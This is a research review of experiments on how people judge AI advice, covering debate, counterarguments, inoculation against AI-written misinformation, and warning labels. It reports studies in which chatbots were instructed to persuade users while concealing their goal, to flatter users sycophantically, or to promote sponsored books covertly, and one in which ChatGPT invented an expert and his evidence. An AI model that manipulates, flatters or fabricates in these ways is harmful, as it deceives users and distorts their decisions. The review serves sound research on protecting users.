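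Whether a debate also improves accuracy depends on the adviser it replaces. In the trial by Rahman and colleagues, participants overall were correct about 84% of the time when a single adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. After a debate, they were correct 70% of the time. A single adviser would match that if it were right about 70% of the time, because 0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 37 is about 70. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, people would be correct about 79% of the time, so replacing it with a debate would make them less accurate. These estimates assume that people would respond to a better adviser's arguments in the same way.

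In a related criticism, Recchia and colleagues said they knew of no published test in which people judged answers better with a method such as debate than with a modern model that argued for the answer it preferred. It is easier for such a method to do better than an adviser that argues for the wrong side half the time.

Debates seem to work best when the judge can check part of what the debaters say. Carro and colleagues review earlier experiments on reading comprehension, in which debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. In some of those experiments, debaters could support their arguments with verified quotes, so the judge knew at least that the quoted words were in the text. Short debates without full access to the information did not improve accuracy.

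A counterargument should therefore help if the case for the truth tends to be better than the case for the error, as it was for Neptune's moons, or if the counterargument directs readers to something they can check for themselves. Debate can help with the first condition, because each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. For the second, the freelancers' lists of things to look up show that suggesting a check is not enough. The suggestion has to lead to the flaw, and readers have to be willing to count what they find against the AI.

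### Second opinions and devil's advocates

A second opinion may give people another answer without a reason to prefer it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, of which it had got 46 right and 76 wrong. When people saw the AI's top two answers, they did much better on the questions it had got right but barely improved on the others. Breaking a question into smaller tasks, which people completed without seeing the AI's answers, did not produce this imbalance.

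Several AIs can also create a new cue. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, counts people as relying on the panel when they follow its majority. A user can do that by counting votes, without reading any arguments. If the AIs learned from similar data, they may share a mistake, and their agreement would make the wrong answer look safer.

Second opinions from other people may be more useful. Carro and colleagues combined the judgements of three people who had each read the same debate. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, and the combined judgement was right 65.3% of the time when the researchers weighted votes by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added little or nothing, so the benefit seems to come from combining independent judgements.

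*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) proposes using a language model as a devil's advocate that challenges an AI's explanation instead of rewording it more smoothly. It cites an earlier experiment in which groups found such a model useful when deciding how far to trust another AI's recommendations. This suggests that people would tolerate a devil's advocate, but they can find a tool useful without making better decisions.

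A counterargument can also address the reader's own mistake. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested AI explanations of why the AI's choice was better than the one a person would probably make, in an experiment with 628 people on choosing suitable exercises. These explanations improved people's own skill at the task more than ordinary explanations did, without reducing their accuracy while they used the AI. People who know more should be better at catching later errors. But when the AI is wrong and the person is right, this type of explanation would argue against the correct answer.

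### Showing counterarguments only some of the time

Counterarguments lead people to reject some right answers, so designers could show them only with doubtful answers. At the rates from the ChatGPT experiment, people judging answers that are right 55% of the time would get about 64% correct with a one-sided explanation and 65% with both sides. For answers that are right 99% of the time, they would get about 86% and 73%. Most of the benefit of being selective therefore comes from omitting counterarguments for good answers. Designers would need a confidence mark that separates good answers from doubtful ones, so this remedy for persuasion would depend on the same information as a reliability display.

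Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, based the timing on the user instead. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses from lists of symptoms, with advice from a simulated AI. After each case, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

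The researchers then showed reasons against the AI's answer when trust was high, which reduced overacceptance, and reasons for it when trust was low, which reduced underacceptance. In the best case, this reduced the combined rate of both errors by 38% and improved accuracy by 20%. A forced pause also reduced overacceptance, but not underacceptance.

Neither explanation of overacceptance fully accounts for this result. High trust in a source should lead people to defer to it, yet arguments about the particular answer reduced the errors that came with that trust. Perhaps the counterargument, like the pause, interrupted people who would otherwise have accepted the answer without reading. The method also requires a way to know when trust is high. Srinivasan and Thomason had to ask people about their trust after every case because they could not predict it accurately enough from how people used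 the system.

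## Discrediting the source or correcting the content of a misleading AI article

A counterargument can also lower people's trust in the AI that wrote it, so it is hard to tell whether the argument or the lower trust produced the effect. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested one remedy aimed at the source of a misleading article and another aimed at its content in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. Their two experiments included 1,223 American adults.

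### The article and the remedies

The article argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. The researchers chose this topic because people in a pilot test had heard of the theory but knew little about it and had no firm view. For the first experiment, they asked ChatGPT for a one-sided case and edited its replies into a 529-word article. For the second, they asked it to make up statements and used the seven that pilot readers found most persuasive. One cited a Professor Michael Roberts, whose research supposedly showed that tax incentives for technology start-ups raised innovation and patent filings by 30%. ChatGPT had invented the professor, the conference where he supposedly spoke and the evidence.

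Some readers saw the article under ChatGPT's name and others under a human name, Alex Kennedy. A control group read a text that made no case for the theory. After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated seven statements about the theory from 0 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree), including that lower taxes for companies and high earners would ultimately benefit all of society. The average rating, with some items reverse-scored, measured how much the article had influenced a person's reasoning. Another eight items measured general trust in AI-generated information.

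The researchers tested the remedies only on the version of the article with ChatGPT's name. The inoculation came before the article and explained that AI systems absorb human biases from their training data and can produce false claims. The second experiment used a longer inoculation, which also warned that AI tools invent statistics, quotes and studies, and that people with a hidden agenda can use these tools to mislead.

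The first experiment also tested a disclaimer and a message meant to raise trust in AI. The message appeared before the article and praised the large amount of data behind AI systems and the safeguards companies had built. The disclaimer appeared after the article and was ChatGPT's own: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

The second experiment tested a 77-word correction shown after the article. It told readers that a fact-check had found some of the arguments misleading, and it listed criticisms of the theory, such as that it mostly benefits the wealthy. It did not address the seven arguments individually. Another group received both the inoculation and the correction.

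### How much each remedy achieved

The table gives effects on reasoning as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Spearing and colleagues report *d* for the inoculation and the correction in the second experiment. The other values are calculated from the paper's *F* statistics as *d* ≈ √(2*F*/*n*), where *n*, the number of people per group, is about 100.

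| Effect on agreement with the article's position | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Article under a human name, compared with control | +0.45* | +0.66* |
| Article under ChatGPT's name, compared with control | +0.64* | +0.85* |
| Adding the disclaimer | −0.07 | – |
| Adding the inoculation | −0.07 | −0.25 |
| Adding the correction | – | −0.36* |
| Adding both inoculation and correction | – | −0.65* |

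An asterisk marks a significant difference.

The inoculation lowered general trust in AI-generated information by about 0.4 standard deviations in each experiment, but it did not significantly reduce the article's influence on reasoning. The trust-raising message and the disclaimer had no significant effect on trust or on the article's influence. The correction removed a little over 40% of that influence, and the correction and inoculation together removed about three quarters.

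Spearing and colleagues conclude that the combination eliminated the article's influence. Agreement in that group was no longer significantly above the control group's, but it was still about 0.2 standard deviations higher, and the experiment was too small to distinguish that difference from zero.

### Was the content doing the work?

Researchers usually class inoculation as a remedy for persuasion, but the first version tested acted only on readers' view of the source and gave them nothing to use against an argument about taxes. If the article's content was persuading people, that version should have failed and a correction of the content should have succeeded, which is roughly what happened. The results for the author's name also fit this explanation. If readers had been deferring to AI in particular, the article should have been less persuasive under a human name, but the difference was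 not significant in either experiment.

The comparison between names counts against special deference to AI. But readers knew nothing about Alex Kennedy and may give any published article some credit, so they may still have deferred to this one because it looked like a finished piece of writing.

The evidence that the two remedies differ is also weaker than it looks. The correction had a significant effect and the inoculation did not, but the two effects did not differ significantly (p = .41). An experiment with about 100 people per group would miss a true effect of 0.25 more often than it would detect it.

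The inoculation also worked better in the second experiment, where it described invented experts and statistics just before people read an article full of them. That version taught people about a misleading technique as well as discrediting the source. Its larger effect could be due to this addition or to chance.

The correction gave readers a fact-check's verdict, which they could accept without weighing the criticisms, so it wasn't purely about content either. The correction also came after the article and the inoculation before it, so the experiment changed the timing and the target together. In *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024), attacking a source's credibility after people had read its claim reduced the claim's influence, though less than a correction did. In one experiment the attack revealed a conflict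 of interest, which gives readers a reason to doubt that particular claim, whereas a passage on the weaknesses of AI applies to everything an AI writes.

Adding the inoculation to the correction lowered agreement further, though only just significantly (p = .047). It should have made no difference if only the content had influenced readers. The separate effects of 0.25 and 0.36 add up to 0.61, close to the 0.65 for both together. Similarly, in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the adviser's record and the conversation seemed to have separate effects. Most plausibly, the article's source had some influence on readers and its arguments had more.

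Spearing and colleagues suggest another explanation for the combined result. Inoculated readers may have doubted the article but known too little economics to find its flaws until the correction pointed them out. On this account, discrediting a source works best on people with moderate knowledge of the subject, because beginners can't produce a counterargument even when they are suspicious and experts don't need a warning to produce one. The researchers did not test this. They also suggest that readers may have ignored the warning because they felt confident they could spot false information themselves.

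Distrust of a source may affect what people choose to read more than what they believe. *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources* (Chun, Durbin and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which inoculation steered people away from unreliable sources but did not neutralise the misinformation. An AI user who reacted the same way would ask the assistant less often, and so would get fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

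### A correction needs someone who knows the answer

Corrections have the advantage that a publisher can attach them only to articles that are wrong, while a warning about AI also applies to accurate ones. The experiment could not measure this advantage because Spearing and colleagues used no accurate AI text. Their results show how far each remedy reduced the influence of a bad article, but not whether it improved discernment.

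Nobody has checked which of an assistant's everyday answers are wrong. Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 questions right, and an automatic checker adds a correction to 80% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. On average, the checker would correct 8 wrong answers and 4.5 right ones, so more than a third of its corrections would be mistaken. If people find corrections convincing, those mistakes would make them reject right answers.

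People usually still rely somewhat on a false claim in their reasoning after a clear and credible correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Spearing and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that put the average effect of corrections at *d* = 0.82, more than twice the effect of their own correction. They suggest that a more detailed correction would have worked better, since theirs did not address every misleading argument. The experiment also had no group that read the correction without the article, so the criticisms may have lowered agreement with the theory by themselves. If so, readers found the article's arguments as convincing as before and weighed them against the criticisms.

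### Inoculation with an activity

Two later studies found that discrediting AI as a source can work. In *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation*, 400 people read either a neutral article or a misleading AI-generated one about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Before the misleading article, some read an explanation of how AI-generated information can mislead, and others read it and did an educational activity. Both versions reduced trust in AI and weakened the article's effect on beliefs. The version with the activity had larger effects, but neither removed the article's influence entirely.

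The passive version was much like the inoculation that had no significant effect on the economics article. The subject may explain the different results. Many people have political leanings that affect how they see tax cuts, but few have a settled view on nanoparticles, so their trust in the source may influence them more. Alternatively, source-focused inoculation may have a modest effect everywhere that experiments with about 100 people per group sometimes miss.

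*AI-Podcast Misinformation* repeated the comparison with 500 people, using an AI-generated podcast about the same sunscreen claims. Both passive and active inoculation weakened the podcast's effect on beliefs, but only passive inoculation significantly lowered general trust in AI. With the economics article, trust had fallen but reasoning had hardly changed. A fall in general trust is therefore a poor sign that a remedy has worked.

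*A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) describes a synthesis of 24 publications with more than 33,000 participants. Information given in advance, such as short explanations of how AI generates text and reminders that it makes errors, reduced the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. Labels on the content had much less consistent effects. These findings concern perceived credibility, which is not the same as influence on reasoning.

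Neither sunscreen study gave people accurate AI-generated claims about sunscreen. The active version may have helped people recognise a misleading text, or it may have made them doubt whatever came next.

### More suspicion without better judgement

*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) did include true items. In the study, 897 Canadian adults were randomly assigned to watch one of two short videos or no video. One video showed how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. The other showed the same tools making a poem and a picture about a car made of potatoes. Everyone then saw eight news items, four genuine and four AI-generated fakes, each with a headline and an image, and judged whether the event had happened.

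The researchers analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates discernment (here called discrimination) from a general tendency to answer "false". If *H* is the share of false items that a person calls false, and *F* is the share of true items that the person calls false, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a negative *c* means a bias towards "false". Someone who calls 60% of false items and 40% of true items false has a *d′* of 0.5 and no bias. If a warning raises these figures to 70% and 51%, the person catches more fakes, but *d′* is still 0.5 and only the bias has changed.

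People who watched the video about disinformation had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake than people who saw no video (p = .019). If half of people would otherwise call an item fake, about 54% would do so after the video. The increase did not differ significantly between true and false items. Viewers were also no better at telling true items from false ones, with an average *d′* of 0.14 after the disinformation video and 0.12 without a video. Many viewers said they felt scared and no longer knew "what to believe".

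The evidence for greater suspicion is weaker than the evidence for the lack of improvement. The increase appears in an analysis that treats each person's eight answers as independent, which can make a difference look more certain than it is. When the researchers calculated *c* for each person, the groups did not differ significantly (p = .117).

The task was also very hard. The average *d′* for the whole sample was about 0.15, which corresponds to roughly 53% correct for an unbiased person, barely better than chance. The video gave no advice on how to spot a fake, so it had little chance of improving accuracy. Tulin and colleagues describe it as a forewarning like those in the news media, and their result applies more to general alarm about AI than to training.

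### Learning to recognise manipulation

Most modern inoculation research teaches people about manipulation techniques instead of discrediting a source. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* describes videos on five techniques: emotional manipulation, incoherent arguments, false dilemmas, scapegoating and personal attacks. Each video warns of a coming attempt to mislead, explains what is wrong with the technique, and gives a harmless example, such as an incoherent argument from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

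The largest analysis of this work, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos both made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. On this evidence, technique-focused inoculation does what the Canadian video failed to do.

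*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* had earlier reached the opposite conclusion. It found that an inoculation game that teaches people how fake news works made them more inclined to call posts false, but improved their ability to tell true posts from false ones little or not at all. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford points out that all 33 experiments in the meta-analysis came from the same extended research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false items with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, adding more of them does not remove it. Stafford still counts the meta-analysis as evidence that inoculation works.

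Five studies with 7,286 people, reported in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024), suggest where the problem may lie. The researchers based headlines on real examples of true and false news and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. A video on emotional manipulation helped people recognise it, but didn't make them better at telling true headlines from false ones. They did improve when the researchers added an accuracy prompt, which draws attention to whether a claim is true. Stephan Lewandowsky co-wrote both this paper and the meta-analysis, so the disagreement is not simply between rival camps.

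The two results are compatible if they concern different skills. Recognising a technique helps people judge truth only to the extent that the technique is more common in false claims than in true ones. If it appears in 60% of false items and 20% of true ones, spotting it triples the odds that an item is false. Pennycook and colleagues note that earlier studies had mostly tested technique recognition on invented materials that made no true or false claims. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* has a similar limitation. In this Instagram field study, people who had seen a 19-second video were 21 percentage points better at identifying manipulation in a headline, and the effect lasted five months, but the quiz did not ask whether the headline was true.

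Misleading techniques also differ in how well people can learn to spot them without becoming suspicious of everything. *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (2025) tested three videos about fallacies. Each helped people detect the fallacy it covered, but only the one on straw man arguments, which misrepresent an opponent's position, made them better at distinguishing fallacious from sound content. The video on moving the goalposts seemed to raise distrust of both.

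The accuracy prompt improved discernment by raising belief in true headlines. The equivalent for AI answers is reducing underacceptance, which would not obviously help someone who already accepts too much. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the researchers attribute the effect to people's tendency to overlook accuracy when they use social media. A prompt draws their attention to accuracy, much as a cognitive forcing function does. Someone who asks an AI a factual question presumably cares about accuracy already, so they may gain less.

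Wrong AI answers may also contain few of the techniques that the videos teach. There is no reason to expect scapegoating or appeals to outrage in an answer that gets a tax rule wrong by mistake. Invented evidence is a more useful sign, because accurate answers should not contain any. But a reader who has learned that AI systems invent experts still can't tell from the page that Professor Roberts is invented, and has to look him up.

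## Warning users that a chatbot may persuade or flatter them

Looking up Professor Roberts would show that the expert was invented, but a search helps less when a chatbot cites only real facts and leaves out those that favour the other side. Forewarning is meant to help in such cases by alerting people to this possibility before the conversation. Two large projects from 2026 seem to have conflicting results on whether it works. In one, a short warning roughly halved the effect of political arguments. In the other, labels on a flattering chatbot lowered people's opinion of it but did not reliably change how they judged their own behaviour.

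### A short warning before a political argument

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave Americans a warning that took only a few seconds to read. It explained that language models can sound convincing without being accurate or balanced, that they sometimes make honest mistakes, and that someone may have instructed them to persuade or manipulate, for example by stressing one side of an issue. The part about instructions and one-sidedness is the forewarning, while the part about mistakes resembles an ordinary accuracy disclaimer, which had weak effects on the logic questions described earlier.

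In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. Before and after the conversation, they answered four questions about topics such as denser housing in their neighbourhood, and chose which of two charities should get a $100 donation. In the second study, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. In both studies the model argued against the person's starting position. If that position was near the middle of the scale, the researchers chose at random which side the model would argue.

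The warning reduced the model's influence by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first study (p = .001) and by 3.2 points in the second (p = .053). Some people in the second study also learned which answer the model had instructions to argue for. Their attitudes moved 3.5 points less than those of people without a warning, a reduction not significantly different from the general warning's. The extra detail may have added little because a chatbot's first reply usually shows which answer it is arguing for.

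Pooling the two studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The reduction in points was 2.06 (0.73 to 3.40), which is only about a quarter of the 8.4 points that people who saw no warning moved on average. The percentages differ because the researchers calculated one for each topic or style of argument before averaging, so a small drop in points became a large percentage wherever the model had moved people little. The average of 8.4 points is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3.

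But some of those 8.4 points may not be persuasion. People who first answer near one end of a scale tend to answer closer to the middle the next time, and in these studies the model usually pushed in that direction. If this shift accounts for some of the change, the model's influence was smaller than 8.4 points and the warning removed a larger share of it. The evidence that the warning worked is good, but the estimate that it removed half of the influence is rough.

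Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which was not significant. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people against persuasion without making them suspicious of AI in general. Alternatively, people who had just read about manipulation may have been reluctant to admit that the chatbot had persuaded them. The donation choice partly guards against this because money depended on it, but it made up only a fifth of the score in the first study.

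### Disclosing the chatbot's purpose

A British experiment gives stronger evidence that information about a chatbot's purpose matters. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both marking the content as AI-generated. The third group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal.

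Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points when people could read the instructions. The AI label did not reduce the rise, even though 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it. It added almost no new information, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. These results suggest that this information alone does little to reduce a chatbot's influence.

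Forewarning can get people to argue back or make the source look worse, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found signs of both. People who had read the instructions reported more counterarguing, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and rated the chatbot 5 points colder out of 100. They also wrote slightly more messages than people without a label, so they had not stopped taking part. Counterarguing and warmth were measured only after attitudes, so it is unclear whether they changed before or after attitudes did. The instruction to conceal the goal may also have discredited the chatbot more than the news that it was campaigning, but the experiment did not test the two separately.

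### Labels on a chatbot that takes the user's side

A chatbot can also mislead people by agreeing with them. Researchers call an AI system sycophantic if it tends to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable.

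Three of the four groups saw a label in a banner that stayed above the chat. The basic label only identified the chatbot as an AI. The sycophancy label added that it might agree with users and validate them even when they were wrong. The harm label also mentioned negative effects on relationships and well-being. Afterwards, people rated the chatbot, how right they thought they had been, and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves.

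The table shows each label's effect compared with no label, in standard deviations (*d*). Brackets give 95% confidence intervals, and an asterisk marks a significant difference.

| Outcome | Basic label | Sycophancy label | Harm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | under 0.08 either way | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Trust in its performance | under 0.08 either way | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Perceived objectivity | under 0.08 either way | −0.11* | −0.11* |
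| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 [−0.15, 0.06] | −0.08 [−0.19, 0.03] | −0.09 [−0.20, 0.02] |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 [−0.08, 0.14] | +0.06 [−0.05, 0.17] | −0.01 [−0.12, 0.09] |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between how people perceive an AI and how far it influences them, and they worry that labels could give a false sense of protection. Their data support a weaker claim, that the labels had no large effect on influence. Before the experiment, they set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about. A helpful label would lower people's belief that they were in the right, and the intervals for the sycophancy and harm labels include reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, respectively. For willingness to repair the conflict, the interval for the sycophancy label includes an improvement of 0.17, and only the basic and harm labels clearly failed to produce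 a worthwhile improvement.

The harm label changed perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was significant, and belief in being right by 0.09, which was not. These effects are too close to suggest that the label worked on one outcome and failed on the other. The contrast between perceived objectivity and willingness to repair the conflict is clearer, because the label had almost no effect on willingness to repair.

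Everyone in the experiment talked to the sycophantic model, so the results can't show how much influence a label could have removed. Evidence of such influence comes from earlier work. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), for example, found that people were less willing to repair a conflict after talking to a sycophantic AI than after talking to a non-sycophantic one.

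Ye, Kraut and Rathje (2026) pooled six interventions with 3,982 participants and found a wider gap. The interventions lowered perceived objectivity by 0.23, on a measure close to *d*, but lowered attitude change by only 0.04. The inoculation that Spearing and colleagues placed before their economics article likewise lowered trust in AI without significantly lowering the article's influence.

Another reason people's ratings of a chatbot are a poor measure of whether a warning protects them is that people like agreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective version of an AI at 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic version at 4.47. A warning label could lower the sycophantic version's rating to 3.66 without making its advice any less one-sided.

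Some lawmakers are nevertheless considering labels of this kind. Ibrahim and colleagues cite two bills, California's SB 243 on companion chatbots and New York's S9051B on AI companions and minors. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) suggest that training users in prompting and AI literacy may also not be enough on its own to give them independent advice, and they call for changes to the systems as well.

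### A warning and "Sponsored" labels in a bookshop

A shopping experiment can test what people choose instead of what attitudes they report. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers made a random fifth of the displayed books "sponsored", so about 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance.

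| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

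Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

The warning and labels nearly doubled the detection score, but the 5.7-point drop in sponsored choices was not significant. A small benefit is possible, since the published standard errors are compatible with a drop of up to about 12 points. The data rule out a drop of about 20 points, which the warning would have needed to halve the chatbot's influence, as the disclosure of instructions did in the British experiment. The researchers recruited the two groups a few weeks apart, which weakens the comparison.

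The chatbots' methods may explain why the labels did so little. The chatbots praised nearly all the sponsored books and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. They also added caveats to the other books and gave them flat, brief descriptions. Playing down the alternatives in these ways had the strongest association with choosing a sponsored book, although the researchers did not vary these methods at random. Shoppers can use a "Sponsored" label to discount the praise for one book, but the label gives them no sign that the chatbot has undersold the others.

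Shoppers may also have seen no reason to resist. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the rest, and someone who liked the sound of one lost little by taking it. People could then keep their book or take a dollar instead, and they kept the book about as often in every group. After the researchers fully explained the experiment, the share who wanted to keep their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group where the chatbot had promoted some titles, including the group that had seen the warning. Salvi and colleagues infer that people learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

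### Why the results might differ

The political and sycophancy results may be closer than they look. In the British experiment, 6.8 points equalled 0.25 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was about 27 points. If the Americans' attitudes varied by a similar amount, the 2.06 points that Orchinik and Rand found would be about 0.08 standard deviations, the same size as the sycophancy label's effect on people's belief that they were in the right. Orchinik and Rand could detect a small effect more easily because they measured attitudes before and after the conversation, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared answers given only afterwards. However, the British effect of 0.25 is larger than any effect within the sycophancy experiment's intervals, so there is probably also a real difference to explain. None of these experiments tested the possible explanations directly.

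Whether a warning works may depend on whether the chatbot argues against the user or agrees with them. People often know some replies to an argument against their own view, and a warning gives them a reason to use those replies. A user the chatbot agrees with would have to come up with the case against themselves. The chatbot is unlikely to help, since *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that sycophantic answers mentioned the other person in a conflict, and that person's point of view, less often. A label warning that the chatbot may agree too readily doesn't tell the user what the other person would have said.

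A chatbot's agreement also gives users a different kind of evidence from an argument. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that she was in the right, and that her chatbot would agree with her 90% of the time if she was right and 30% of the time if she was wrong. Its agreement should raise her estimate to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. After reading a label warning that it may agree even when she is wrong, she might raise the 30% to 60%, but its agreement should still raise her estimate from 50% to 60%. She should ignore the agreement entirely only if she knows that the chatbot agrees just as often when she is wrong, which she can't learn from a label that says it "may" agree.

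Better reasoning may not protect users from agreeable chatbots. According to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50 of simulated users MIT model finds*, Chandra and colleagues simulated perfectly rational users and found that agreeable chatbots could still lead them into confident false beliefs. Warning the simulated users did not fully prevent this.

The subject of the conversation may matter too. A person describing a quarrel is the chatbot's only source of facts about it and has a stake in the verdict. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that flattery works on others while doubting that it works on them. They also cite research in which flattery influenced people who had recognised it as insincere. None of the labels they tested significantly reduced how far people felt understood, validated and cared for. If that feeling is what influences people, neither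 deference to cues nor persuasion by reasons describes the process well, and a warning about accuracy or objectivity would not address it.

Some evidence suggests that the subject of a conversation doesn't fully explain whether warnings work. Ibrahim and colleagues report that in Marvel and Ju (2026), warning labels on sycophantic AI did not reduce overconfidence in political discussions. We would expect this if agreement is harder to resist than opposition. The bookshop result fits less neatly, because a warning had little effect there even though the chatbot was trying to sell books. But shoppers had no prior opinion of an unfamiliar book to defend, so they too may have lacked counterarguments.

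The warnings also differed in content. Orchinik and Rand told people about a technique, the selective use of information, that they could look out for during the conversation. The British card quoted actual instructions. The sycophancy label described a tendency that users may have found hard to recognise in replies to their own story. Vague wording is a less likely explanation, because the general political warning also said only what models can or may do and worked about as well as the specific one. Prominence alone is not enough, since the ineffective AI label in Britain appeared on the same card and banner as the effective disclosure.

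An experiment could separate several of these explanations by giving everyone the same topic and warning, then randomly assigning the chatbot to agree or disagree with each person.

### Attitudes have no answer key

There is no agreed right answer on the death penalty or the minimum wage, so a study of attitudes can't measure discernment. It can show that a warning made people change their views less, but not whether they should have changed them. The same is true of a private quarrel, where the user may have been right, and of a choice between books. In Orchinik and Rand's study, some people heard arguments for background checks on gun buyers and others heard arguments against them. The researchers counted a smaller change in views as success in both cases, so at least some of the protection must have been against whichever side had the better case.

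A warning that halved all of a chatbot's influence would also reduce discernment. Suppose the chatbot's accurate arguments move people 12 points towards the truth and its misleading ones move them 8 points away from it. Discernment, the gap between the two, is 4 points. If a warning halves both effects to 6 and 4, the gap shrinks to 2. People would believe fewer falsehoods, but they would also learn less from a chatbot that corrected a mistake. Orchinik and Rand say that future work should try to make people more discerning instead of more sceptical in general, and that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories.

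### A short lesson before puzzles with right answers

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 final-year students in Estonia eight mathematical puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Half of the solutions were wrong but looked plausible at first. Beforehand, 19 students read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well, with examples of its errors. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

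| | General introduction | Literacy lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong solutions | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Accepted right solutions | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Discernment | 25 points | 14 points |

Overacceptance fell by 7 points, which was not significant, while acceptance of correct solutions fell by a significant 18 points (p = .025). The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious without helping them identify wrong solutions.

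The figures are very uncertain because there were so few students. The fall in acceptance of right solutions comes from 28 rejections out of 76 after the lesson, compared with 13 out of 68 without it. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who had read the lesson in less than 30 seconds, which may have left a more careful group than random assignment would have. This exclusion should have favoured the lesson if the lesson had any effect on careful readers.

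Students who took longer over wrong solutions rejected more of them, and the same was true of right solutions. Students who had read the lesson also felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations, which were what they needed to know. Feeling better informed was therefore as poor a guide to their performance as trust ratings had been to influence.

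Other results are mixed. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023) in which a five-minute text reduced both overacceptance and underacceptance. Peters and Scharlau asked people to classify images of geometric shapes with AI advice that got worse during the task. According to TRR 318's summary of the study, *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

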